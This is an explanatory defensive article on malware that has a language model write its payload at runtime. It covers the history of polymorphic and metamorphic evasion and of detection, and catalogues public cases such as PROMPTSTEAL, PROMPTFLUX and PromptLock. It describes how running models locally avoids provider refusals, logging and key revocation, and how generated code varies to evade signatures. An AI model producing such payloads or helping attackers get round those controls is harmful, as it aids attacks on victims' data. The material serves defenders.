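# Defending against malware that generates its code with a local language model

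## What is malware that writes its code with a local model?

Malware that writes its code with a local language model arrives without some or all of its harmful code. The program carries a plain-language description of what that code should do, and a language model turns the description into working code after the program starts. If the model runs on the victim's machine, or on hardware the attacker controls, no AI company can refuse the request, record it or cut off access. Researchers built working prototypes in 2025. Security firms have also found real attacks that use this method, but with models run by an outside company.

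### Payloads, models and detection

NIST, the US standards institute, defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's data and systems. In everyday use, the word also covers any other program meant to harm the person whose computer runs it. The payload is the part that does the harm, for instance by encrypting files for ransom or stealing passwords. The rest of the program gets the payload onto the machine and starts it. Ordinary malware comes with its payload already written, but with runtime generation, a language model writes the payload while the malware is running.

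A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large body of writing, much of it source code, sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine which fragment of text is likely to come next. Given a request for a script that lists the files in a folder, the model writes one fragment by fragment. The script does nothing until another program runs it. Most set-ups choose each fragment partly at random, so the same request can produce two scripts that look different but do the same job, or a script that does not work.

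Most people use hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and receive requests over the internet. The provider can log a request, refuse it or block the account behind it. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer has no such control over the copies, though they retain the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A local model runs on the victim's machine or network, or on the attacker's own hardware, with no outside provider. "Small" here means small enough for a personal computer, up to about 20 billion parameters. A model at the upper end of that range barely qualifies, because its parameters alone fill 10 gigabytes of memory at four bits each.

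Security software can detect malware by examining a program's contents or its behaviour. Static detection examines the contents without running the program, often by searching for signatures, which are patterns of bytes or text that identify known malware. Rutgers' *Introduction to Malware and Taxonomy*, a set of university course notes, describes signatures as fast and able to identify exactly which malware is present. However, somebody has to find and analyse a copy of the malware before a signature can be made. Malware authors have long exploited this by making each copy different. Polymorphic malware changes its stored form with each copy, typically through encryption, but executes the same code. Metamorphic malware rewrites the code it executes with each copy, while keeping the same function.

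Behavioural detection relies instead on what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and changes. A program that opens several hundred documents in a minute and overwrites each with scrambled data is suspicious however its code is written. Organisations usually detect such behaviour with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what happens on a computer and raises alerts or blocks suspicious activity. Some also plant decoy files, which have no legitimate use, so any access to one raises an alert. Behavioural detection works only after a program has begun to act, and it can produce false alarms because backup and compression tools also read and write many files.

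### Three things that go by the name of AI malware

According to Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls malware "AI-integrated" if it uses, targets or exploits AI systems. This broad definition includes programs that only steal credentials for AI services. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* makes a narrower distinction between malware that a model helped create and malware that has a model as a working component. Who runs that model also matters to defenders.

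The most ordinary case is malware written with AI help before release. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion on June 3, 2026, which the security firm Huntress investigated. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that mapped the user accounts and computers on the victim's network. Huntress inferred from the script's leftover placeholder server name, surplus fallback methods and excessively colourful output that a model had written it. The model had finished the script before the break-in, so the code no longer changed. SC Media concludes that such one-off scripts defeat signatures, which holds for the first victim. Once an analyst has a copy, a signature can catch the script if the attacker uses it again.

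Other malware sends requests to a hosted model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used such a program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. This was the first time the Google team had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL executed commands that it obtained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face, a platform that offers models over the internet. An open-weight model is not necessarily local, because an attacker can reach it through a provider, and that provider can then intervene.

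This dependence is a weakness for the attacker. SentinelLABS point out that the malware has to carry its instructions and a means of reaching the model, usually an access key, and that it may stop working if the provider revokes the key. The provider may have to revoke many keys, since the PROMPTSTEAL samples held 284 different ones between them. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) adds that a victim's network defences can block the connection to the provider.

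Malware can consult a hosted model without having it write code. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that chooses its next action by a vote among up to four commercial models. Its harmful functions are in the file from the start, so static detection can look for them as usual. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it against a victim.

Malware that uses a local model does not need a model provider. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of ransomware that generates its code at runtime. The researchers tested it only with open models, for two reasons. Cloud providers block requests connected with ransomware and revoke the keys or suspend the accounts used to send them, and anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and run it without a third party.

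Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* looks at several incidents in which malware called on AI at runtime, and finds that the attackers could have achieved the same things by generating the code in advance on their own systems. They could then have tested it. Instead, the code varied from one execution to the next and seems to have failed in a number of cases, partly because of the models' safeguards. The attackers also probably left an audit log with the AI services. Using a local model would avoid the log, but the code would still be unreliable. Whether attackers gain anything by generating code at runtime matters for assessing marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it.

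### What "local" can mean

Writers on the subject use "local" for at least three arrangements, which leave the defender with quite different evidence.

The malware can include its own model, which then needs no outside connection. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*. They tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters and judged them still too demanding for widespread use in malware, though they expect this to become less of a barrier as compact models improve. Part of the difficulty is size. At four bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 750 megabytes, while all of CLOSEDQUORUM takes up 16.4 megabytes.

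The model may also be on the machine already. Security specialists call it "living off the land" when an intruder uses legitimate tools already present on a system, and Oesch and colleagues extend the idea to language models that an organisation or its staff have installed. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) notes that the number of machines with a model is growing because browsers now ship with small ones. An intruder who relies on an installed model has no download to hide but cannot choose the model, which may be weak or may decline the request. This method does not work on a machine that has no model.

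Malware that uses an AI tool on the victim's machine is not necessarily using a local model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a credential stealer, QUIETVAULT, that used AI command-line tools it found on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Some of these tools run a model on the machine, while others send requests to a hosted model, in which case the provider's logs and account controls still apply.

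Finally, the model can run on the attacker's own server, which makes it "local" only to the attacker. Coverage of PromptLock, a proof of concept that ESET (2025) never saw in an actual attack, shows how easily these meanings of "local" are confused. ESET wrote that PromptLock used its model "locally", but according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock*, ESET thought the requests might go either to a model on the victim's system or through an internal relay to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine describes only the outside server. The difference matters to a defender because reaching an outside server requires traffic to leave the network, and a firewall can block that traffic.

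| Where the model runs | What a model provider can log or revoke | What the defender can still see |
|---|---|---|
| With a provider (for comparison) | Requests and answers; the access key or account | Traffic to the provider; the code's actions |
| On the victim's machine, brought by the malware | Nothing | A large new file; heavy use of memory and processor; the code's actions |
| On the victim's machine before the attack | Nothing, unless the tool there passes requests to a hosted model | Use of the model by an unexpected program; requests and answers, if the organisation logs them; the code's actions |
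| On the attacker's own server | Nothing | Traffic to an unfamiliar server; the code's actions |

"Nothing" in the last row does not fully hold when attackers rent computing power from a cloud company, as Raz and colleagues expect some to do. The company does not supply the model and may never see the requests, but it can shut down the rented machine if someone reports it.

### One run, and where a defender can step in

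When the malware runs, it sends a request to the local model. The model returns code as text, and an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly, executes it. The malware may repeat this cycle for each task.

Static detection can examine the malware's file on disk before the malware generates any code. The file doesn't contain the payload, but it does contain the instructions to the model and whatever the program needs to reach the model. The search toolkit that Fetterman presents has a separate filter for text associated with software that runs models locally. A match proves little by itself, since legitimate AI applications contain the same text.

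Defenders get their next chance to detect or stop the malware when it sends a request to the model. If the request leaves the machine, network monitoring can record it and a firewall can block it. If the model is on the same machine, the request doesn't cross the network, but EDR may still record that an unfamiliar program has contacted the model software, or that something has begun to use a lot of memory. An organisation that runs the model itself can take over part of the provider's role. Oesch and colleagues propose that it log requests and answers along with the user and the time, filter both, and let users switch off code generation if they don't need it. These controls don't help against a model that the attacker brought along or keeps elsewhere.

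A run can fail without any action by the defender if the model refuses the request or produces code with errors. If the code works, the malware may pass it directly from memory to the interpreter, so a scanner that only inspects files on disk won't detect it.

In every row of the table, however, defenders have a chance to detect and stop the code when it runs. Whether a person or a model wrote it, the code has to go through the operating system to open, change or send a document. EDR can record those actions, stop the process and disconnect the machine from the network, and a decoy file can trigger an alert.

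### Does a different author mean different behaviour?

Ransomware has to read and alter files whether a person or a language model writes its code, and a program that steals data has to get the data out. If these actions produce recognisable activity, defenders can still detect the malware without a signature for its code.

Researchers disagree about how much this variation hinders behavioural detection. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), a study of variation in model-written code, assumes that generated payloads will "inevitably produce a runtime behavioral footprint", but it used only static analysis and did not test evasion of behavioural detection. Raz and colleagues argue that execution behaviour also differs on every run, so traditional defences fail. SentinelLABS also warns that unpredictable behaviour might make dynamic detection harder.

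Both positions can be partly right. An attacker's goal requires some actions, such as changing files, but the order, pace and choice of tools can vary from run to run. A detector tuned to one sequence of steps could therefore miss a variant that a detector of mass file changes would catch.

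## How did polymorphic malware defeat signatures, and how did behavioural detection answer it?

Malware authors have varied the code of their programs since the late 1980s, long before language models could generate it. Each method left something unchanged from copy to copy, and defenders learned to look for that. In the first encrypted viruses, the unchanged part was a short decoding routine. When virus writers began to vary that routine, defenders searched memory for the decoded program instead. Later the decoded program began to vary as well, and defenders had to rely more on what it did.

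### Encrypted viruses

Much early malware consisted of viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Scanners of the time searched files for signatures. A German programmer wrote the Cascade virus in 1987. According to the virus history *1986-1987 The Prologue*, the programmer encrypted most of the virus and left only a small stub unencrypted to decrypt the rest, so a signature had to come from the first couple of dozen bytes. The security firm Kaspersky adds that Cascade used the size of the infected file as its key. The encrypted part therefore differed between files of different sizes.

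For example, computers store the word HELLO as five numbers: 72, 69, 76, 76 and 79. Suppose file A stores the word with 5 added to each number, and file B with 11 added.

| | File A (key 5) | File B (key 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 77 74 81 81 84 | 83 80 87 87 90 |
| Stored numbers read as text | MJQQT | SPWWZ |
| Toy hash (sum of the stored numbers) | 397 | 427 |
| Numbers after subtracting the key | 72 69 76 76 79 | 72 69 76 76 79 |
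| Decoded text | HELLO | HELLO |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's bytes. Security firms exchange hashes of known malware, and real ones are far longer than the toy hash in the table. Neither the hash nor the stored bytes of file A will lead a scanner to file B. The decoded word can't change, because a program that needs the word HELLO has no use for anything else. (This encoding is also a weak one. The steps from each number to the next are −3, +7, 0 and +3 in both files, so a scanner could search for the steps. Stronger encryption removes such patterns.)

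The virus also needs a routine to do the subtracting, called a decryptor, and a processor can't run that routine while it is encoded. In Cascade the decryptor was the same in every copy. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper from the security firm Symantec, point out that the decryptor of such a virus is usually distinctive enough for a signature. A match doesn't identify the exact variant, but the antivirus program can then decrypt the body to find out which one it is.

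### Variable decryptors and wildcard signatures

Virus writers therefore began to vary the decryptor. Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic virus, 1260, in 1990. He combined Cascade's self-encryption with the code of an older virus, Vienna, which Ralf Burger had published in a book. Washburn's virus also put junk instructions into its decryptor. These did nothing except change the decryptor's length and appearance, so a simple search string no longer matched every copy.

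Scanners could respond with wildcard signatures, which fix some bytes and leave others open. The pattern H?LLO matches both HELLO and HALLO. Such signatures work well when the variable parts stay in known positions. Regswap, a Windows virus from December 1998, used the same code in each copy but changed the registers, the processor's small storage slots. Ször and Ferrie explain that a wildcard string can detect Regswap by the bytes that its copies share. However, each open position makes an accidental match with a harmless program more likely, and junk code of varying length shifts the fixed bytes out of position.

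Even an exact match can be a false positive. Ször and Ferrie describe a four-byte pattern that represents an instruction common in viruses but also appears in the middle of a different, harmless instruction. To tell the two apart, a scanner needs a disassembler, which splits the bytes into separate instructions.

In the early 1990s, the virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that others could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. When Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners against viruses that used it, most scanners missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie warn that such a miss rate can build up to 100% on a single machine if the owner keeps replacing the detected files from backups. If the virus reinfects every restored file and each new copy has a 10% chance of escaping the scanner, the share of files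 with an undetected copy after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22.

A large number of variants doesn't by itself make a virus hard to detect. The BadBoy virus reordered its eight subroutines each generation, giving 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Ghost, from 2000, had ten subroutines and 3,628,800 possible orders. Ször and Ferrie note that search strings can detect both, because the viruses reorder their subroutines without rewriting them. Likewise, the number of different scripts a language model can produce doesn't by itself show that they are hard to detect.

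### Emulating a program until it decodes itself

Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) reported that antivirus firms often needed days or months to create the detection routines for a single polymorphic virus. Ször and Ferrie later described almost the reverse, with virus writers spending weeks or months on a new polymorphic virus that a researcher might deal with in a few minutes or a few days. One reason they give is that virus writers had few efficient engines to reuse. Emulation also accounted for a large part of the change.

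The technique, which Nachenberg (1997) calls generic decryption in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, makes the virus decrypt itself. The lecture slide *Generic Decryption* lists three parts of such a scanner, which are an emulator, a signature scanner and a module that controls the emulation. The antivirus program loads the suspect file into the emulator, which imitates a processor in software, so the virus can't touch the real computer. The control module lets the file run for a while. Whatever junk the decryptor contains, it eventually writes the decoded virus into the emulator's memory, where the signature scanner searches for known strings. For the two files in the table, the emulator would do the subtraction in each and get HELLO both times.

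One signature can then cover every copy because, as the patent *Polymorphic virus detection module* explains, the mutation engine only produces new decryption routines.

Emulation is slow, however. Stepan, writing for Microsoft, notes that a very complex polymorphic virus would take unreasonably long to decrypt itself in an emulator. A scanner with thousands of files to check has to limit the time it spends on each, so some virus writers made their viruses do a lot of pointless work first. Other viruses acted only under certain conditions. Ször and Ferrie imagine a detection test run on a Sunday with thousands of samples that replicate only from Monday to Friday. They conclude that no emulator will catch every virus.

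Runtime generation creates a different problem for emulation. A polymorphic virus contains everything needed to decode its payload, whereas here the payload doesn't exist until the model generates it. An emulator could run the program up to its request to the model, but it would then need a model to respond, and the response might differ from the one the victim's computer would receive.

### Metamorphic viruses

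As emulation spread, virus writers began changing the virus body itself, so that the code differed even after decryption, as Beaucamps explains in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*. Ször and Ferrie distinguish these metamorphic viruses from polymorphic ones by whether an analyst can copy the complete decrypted body from memory at some moment while the virus is running. This is possible with a polymorphic virus but not with a complex metamorphic one.

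The closest historical relative of runtime generation is probably Apparition, the first known 32-bit Windows virus to evolve without a polymorphic decryptor. It carried its own source code. If it found a compiler (a program that turns source code into an executable) on the victim's machine, it added junk to the source or removed some, then compiled a new copy that looked completely different. Ször and Ferrie remark that source code is much simpler to vary than machine code, and that the method would be more dangerous on Linux, where compilers are commonly installed by default. Apparition never became a major problem. Like malware that uses a model already on the victim's computer, it depended on a legitimate tool that many machines didn't have.

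Other metamorphic viruses rewrote themselves in different ways. Evol, from July 2000, changed even the constants in its code, so wildcard strings based on those constants failed after the third generation. Zmist, by the Russian virus writer Zombie, took apart the program it was infecting, moved blocks of code aside, inserted itself among them and rebuilt the file. It also replaced its own instructions with equivalents. Ször and Ferrie called it one of the most complex binary viruses ever written, yet they saw no infected program crash in their tests. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) describes Simile, released in March 2002 by a writer calling himself The Mental Driller, as the latest product of this development. Simile could shrink its code to a simpler form and expand it again in a new way.

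Rewriting had to preserve what the virus did, and defenders used this in several ways. In some families, including Puron, every copy ran the same core instructions in the same order, with only junk and jumps between them. A disassembler can strip out the junk, and a small program can check whether the core instructions appear in the expected order. For ACG, an older metamorphic virus, Ször and Ferrie recommend tracing the code in an emulator up to its requests to the operating system. The values the virus passed with a request were constant within one class of copies, regardless of the code that led up to the request.

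In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot explores a more general remedy from compiler design. Compilers remove useless instructions and simplify roundabout calculations to make programs faster, and the same techniques can bring different versions of a virus closer to a common form.

Defenders could also look for side effects on the infected file. The encrypted form of Zmist increased the memory reserved for one section of the file by at least 32 kilobytes, without enlarging that section on disk. A scanner can check for this quickly, but some compressed programs have the same feature, so the check raises false alarms.

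### Variants from the attacker's server

Analysts who obtain a virus that carries its mutation engine can study the engine. The operators of Storm, malware that spread by email from January 2007, prevented this by keeping the engine on their own servers and distributing only the variants it produced. The packaging of the file changed from one variant to the next, but the program inside still had to join the operators' network of infected computers and carry out their commands. Attackers who have a model write their code in advance, the alternative that Wiz raises, can likewise distribute the variants without the model.

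Dark Reading's *Tech Insight* reports that the testing institute AV-Test counted 973,000 unique malware samples in 2006 and almost 5.5 million in 2007. The count covers all malware. Many of the samples were presumably repackaged copies of the same few programs, but analysts still couldn't examine millions of files by hand.

Sandboxes automated part of the work. A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, on which software starts a suspicious file and records what it does. After a few minutes, the system produces a report of the files the program created or changed, the other programs it started and the servers it contacted, then resets the machine for the next sample. A sandbox can run the real operating system, whereas an emulator inside a scanner imitates a processor and as much of Windows as its developers have managed to copy. The reports for two variants should be similar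 even if the files have no bytes in common. Dark Reading mentions two sandboxes of the period, Anubis and CWSandbox, but also tools for making malware that could hide from sandboxes and virtual machines. Organisations with sensitive data may also be unable to send their samples to an outside service.

### Why no detector is right about every program

Fred Cohen had shown years earlier that none of these methods could be perfect. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs, and proves that no detector can always determine correctly whether a program is one. Suppose that a detector, D, could. Someone could then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". D would be wrong either way, because CV infects nothing if D returns "virus" and infects other files if D returns "not a virus". Cohen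 uses a similar construction to show that no program can always determine whether two evolved versions of a virus are equivalent.

The result doesn't depend on how a virus is defined. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives it from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. Evans takes any program P, ensures that it can't infect anything itself, and adds an infection routine that starts when P finishes. The combination is a virus only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Evans notes that similar arguments apply to any other interesting behaviour, harmful or not.

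The proof establishes that every detector makes at least one mistake, but not how often. A detector may very rarely be wrong about the programs that people actually run. Cohen writes that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and that for any particular scheme there is a virus that can get around it. Developers can choose which errors to accept, since a detector that flags every program misses no viruses and one that flags none raises no false alarms. Evans describes commercial products as compromises between annoying their customers and missing too many real viruses.

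Cohen thought behavioural detection faced the same barrier. His example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It is legitimate but meets his definition of a virus, and whether a given use does harm depends on the source code it compiles. To be certain, a detector would have to judge that code by its appearance, which the first argument rules out. Evans, by contrast, sees no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors couldn't be perfect.

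Cohen and Evans disagree less than they appear to, because they have different tasks in mind. Cohen's detector has to predict what a program will do, whereas a monitor that intercepts a program's actions can stop a harmful one when the program attempts it, without predicting it. The difficulty for Evans is defining harmful behaviour precisely enough to block all of it without blocking useful programs.

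### Looking for meaning in the code

Before turning to behaviour, researchers tried to make static detection less dependent on exact bytes. In 2005 Christodorescu and colleagues presented a semantics-aware detector, which compares a program with templates of what harmful code does. One template describes a program that unpacks itself, in which a loop reads data from one area of memory and writes it to another, and the program then jumps to the second area. The template still matches if the program uses different registers or contains added junk. In theory, template matching can't work for every program either; Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include it in their review of undecidable problems in malware analysis.

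Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested how well such methods hold up against an attacker who knows about them. They took three known worms, one from the Klez family and two from MyDoom, and replaced fixed values in the code, such as the address of the next step, with calculations that produced the same values. This makes it hard for a static analyser to work out where the program goes next or which data it uses. The disguised worms still worked. Four commercial scanners had all recognised the originals, but two of them missed all three disguised worms. The other two missed one each and detected the others by patterns in the worms' data.

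The more telling test used an academic detector that searched for the logic of a program copying itself. It identified all three originals but none of the disguised versions. Moser and colleagues didn't run the detector by Christodorescu and colleagues, but argued from its design that it would have the same trouble.

They also built a version of the disguise for which exact analysis amounts to solving 3SAT, a logic problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. The overhead for an attacker was modest. With the simpler version, Linux programs grew by an average of 237%, and processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run.

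The sample was small, with only three worms and a handful of detectors, and the commercial products are almost twenty years old, but the reasoning is less dated. Most such disguises stop working once the code runs, because the processor must eventually carry out the real instructions. Moser and colleagues concluded that static detection needs to be complemented by dynamic analysis, which studies a program while it is running.

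### Learning what normal behaviour looks like

Cohen had already sketched a way to detect viruses by behaviour without requiring certainty. An event that is rare in normal use carries a lot of information when it occurs, and a system can report it once it passes some threshold. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, turned a similar idea into a working method. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or reserve memory. A program can do little damage without making system calls.

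Their method has two stages. In the first, software records a program during normal use and notes which calls follow which, up to a fixed distance. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap makes a file or a block of memory available to the program, and getrlimit looks up a limit on resources.) If the software looks three calls ahead, it obtains this record of normal behaviour:

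| Call | One call later | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

In the second stage, the software checks new activity against the record. Suppose the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs no longer match, including an open directly after another open, which never happened in the normal sequence. For a sequence of *L* calls and a distance of *k*, the largest possible number of mismatches is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2). Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the four mismatches are 22% of the maximum.

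The researchers applied the method to sendmail, a widely used mail program, by sending 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal uses as possible and recording more than 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, a record of about 1,500 entries covered all this activity, which suggested that a complicated program can behave quite regularly. Other common programs differed from sendmail's record in about 5% to 32% of the comparisons.

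Attacks on sendmail stood out less. With windows of eleven calls, one attack produced 5.2% mismatches, several versions of another between 1.7% and 5.3%, and a third only 0.3%. A harmless configuration error, in which two accounts forwarded the same mail to each other, produced 2.3%, so a threshold low enough to catch the third attack would also have flagged the error. The experiment also didn't measure how often false alarms would occur on a busy mail server, because the normal messages were the same ones the researchers had used to build the record. A follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), also collected normal behaviour from live use.

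The method detects deviations from one program's normal behaviour, so it needs no example of the attack. For the same reason, it suits programs with a narrow job. Forrest and colleagues expected it to work partly because most programs' code is static and makes system calls in fixed places. An interpreter that runs whatever script it receives, including one a model has just written, has no comparably narrow range of normal behaviour.

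### Scanning scripts at the moment of execution

Many attackers now use scripts, which are easy to disguise because their source code is text that another script can scramble and restore. Defenders want to examine the script after it has unscrambled itself and before it runs. text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) explains that ordinary security software struggles to do this because a scanner that checks downloaded files gets the scrambled version, while a driver deep in the operating system can monitor files and processes but lacks the context to interpret what it records.

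Windows has an Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) that lets an application request a scan of a script just before passing it to a scripting engine, according to Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware*. The antivirus program examines the text and returns a verdict, and the application can then refuse to run the script. If a script unscrambles a second script and tries to run it, that one can be scanned too. Any application can request a scan, and any antivirus product can supply the verdict. Microsoft says AMSI works with the scripting engines for PowerShell, JavaScript and VBScript, and also with Office.

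AMSI is well placed to inspect code generated at runtime, because the interpreter has to receive the model's code in readable form. But its coverage depends on the programming language, and Microsoft states that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl. The antivirus program still has to recognise the text as harmful. If an attacker has scrambled a known script, AMSI gives the scanner the original, which an old signature may match. A script that a model has just written, however, may be new to everyone, so the scanner needs rules about what the script is going to do. How well those rules work depends partly on how much model-written code varies.

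### From single events to endpoint detection and response

EDR connects the events it records. A sensor notes when a program starts, which program started it and with what command, which files it changes and which servers it contacts. It usually sends these records to a central system, which compares them with rules and statistical models and can search the history of every machine in the organisation.

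Connecting the events matters because most of them are normal on their own. Suppose a word processor opens an invoice, then starts a script interpreter, which contacts a server that nobody in the company has used before and begins to read documents from a shared drive. Interpreters start and machines connect to new servers all the time, but it is much rarer for a word processor to set off the whole chain. Once EDR has flagged the chain, an analyst can search for it on other machines, even without a copy of the script.

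To evade behavioural detection, attackers had to change what a program does to a computer, which may slow the attack or sacrifice part of its goal. Producing new bytes with an engine takes almost no effort. Cohen foresaw both this effect and its limit. He wrote that a virus writer who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it, but that the threshold may still slow the virus down without disturbing legitimate use very much. Attackers went on adapting, and antivirus products kept their signatures as a lightweight check for known malware.

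Behavioural alerts can also come late, because a single suspicious action is seldom enough to identify malware. By the time a pattern is clear, the program may have copied or overwritten some of the data. The loss depends on the kind of attack, and developers have built detectors specifically for ransomware to shorten this delay.

False alarms are a serious problem because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. Take an organisation with 10,000 computers, each of which starts 1,000 programs a day. If its EDR wrongly flags one start in 100,000, the analysts still receive 100 false alarms a day, and a real attack may add only one or two alerts. They can reduce the alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss quieter attacks.

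The hardest cases involve legitimate tools and accounts. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, since the programs would behave as usual. Administrators run scripts that list every user, copy thousands of files or change settings on many machines, and an intruder with an administrator's password can use the same tools to do all of this. Cohen's compiler was an early example of a useful program whose effects depend on its input. A language model that employees have installed to write scripts is a more recent one, and a monitor can't treat every script it writes as an attack.

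## Which cases have been made public, and did any run their model locally?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an attack in which a model on the victim's machine wrote the malware's payload. Researchers have built prototypes that work this way. One piece of malware released by attackers also contained code for it, but the attackers had disabled that code. Most known malware that queries a model while running has used a hosted model.

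The table lists ten cases, roughly in order of age. HYAS and Socket are security firms, and CERT-UA is the Ukrainian government's team for responding to cyberattacks.

| Malware | Who found or built it | What the model had to do | Where the model ran | Used against victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba (2023) | HYAS built it | Write a program that records keystrokes | OpenAI | No, a demonstration |
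| MalTerminal (probably 2023) | SentinelLABS found it | Write ransomware or code for remote control | OpenAI | No sign of it |
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG (2025) | CERT-UA and Google reported it | Write commands that collect documents and system details | Hugging Face | Yes, in Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX (2025) | Google found it | Rewrite the malware's own source code | Google | No, still in development |
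| QUIETVAULT (2025) | Google reported it | Search the computer for more secrets | Unknown; it used AI tools on the victim's machine | Yes |
| PromptLock (2025) | New York University built it; ESET found it | Write scripts that list, copy and encrypt files | Any machine the malware could reach | No, a research prototype |
| HONESTCUE (2025) | Google found it | Write code that fetches and starts more malware | Google | None confirmed |
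| PROMPTSPY (2026) | ESET found it | Choose taps and swipes on a phone | Google | None confirmed |
| SANDWORM_MODE (2026) | Socket found it | Rewrite the malware's own code | The victim's machine, but the function was off | Attackers published it; the rewriting never ran |
| CLOSEDQUORUM (2026) | Cisco Talos found it | Choose the next action | Up to four providers | None confirmed |

### Malware that used a hosted model

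HYAS built BlackMamba to show that a program could get its harmful code from an OpenAI model each time it ran. MalTerminal may be almost as old. SentinelLABS found it in 2025 by searching malware files for access keys and prompts. They dated it to before November 2023 because it relied on an OpenAI API endpoint that the company began to phase out that month. They found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a security test.

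PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case with victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the program posed as an image generator. While the user worked through its menus, it queried the model in the background for one-line Windows commands. Some collected information about the computer, and others copied office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers. An experienced administrator could have written these commands in a few minutes, which fits Wiz's view that attackers gained little by generating code at runtime.

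Google's team found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and concluded that its developer wanted a metamorphic script that would use Gemini, Google's hosted model, to rewrite its own source code. One variant was meant to do this every hour. In the samples, however, the developer had disabled the function that replaced the old code, and the malware had no means of breaking into a device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

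HONESTCUE, from September 2025, gets the source code for a second stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory without changing its own code. The second stage downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that the developer is one person or a small group with modest skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. A single user had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. Google's accounts of HONESTCUE conflict. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for ways to disguise VBScript code, which is what the team had earlier reported about PROMPTFLUX. The February account, described above, is much more detailed and probably correct.

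In the two most recent hosted cases in the table, the model makes decisions but writes no code. PROMPTSPY, a program for spying on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns. ESET first reported that PROMPTSPY used this method to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Google's team then concluded that the malware's developers had planned for other uses, because the goal is a separate setting. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

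CLOSEDQUORUM has a clearer criminal connection, because Fetterman traced its developer to forum posts about payment-card fraud. But the version in circulation had placeholders instead of access keys and a dummy address for the stolen data, so Talos never saw the whole system work.

Malware that uses a model may not depend on it. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that uses a hosted model to rank a victim's assets by value. If the model refuses, the program can switch to another or continue without the ranking.

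### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In late August 2025, ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters to write scripts in Lua, a programming language that works on Windows, Linux and macOS. The scripts could list a victim's files, send copies to the attacker and encrypt the originals. ESET thought the malware might also be meant to destroy files, but that function seemed to be missing.

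ESET's press release (2025) already described PromptLock as a proof of concept, but added that the threat was "very real". News coverage was less cautious. For example, Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

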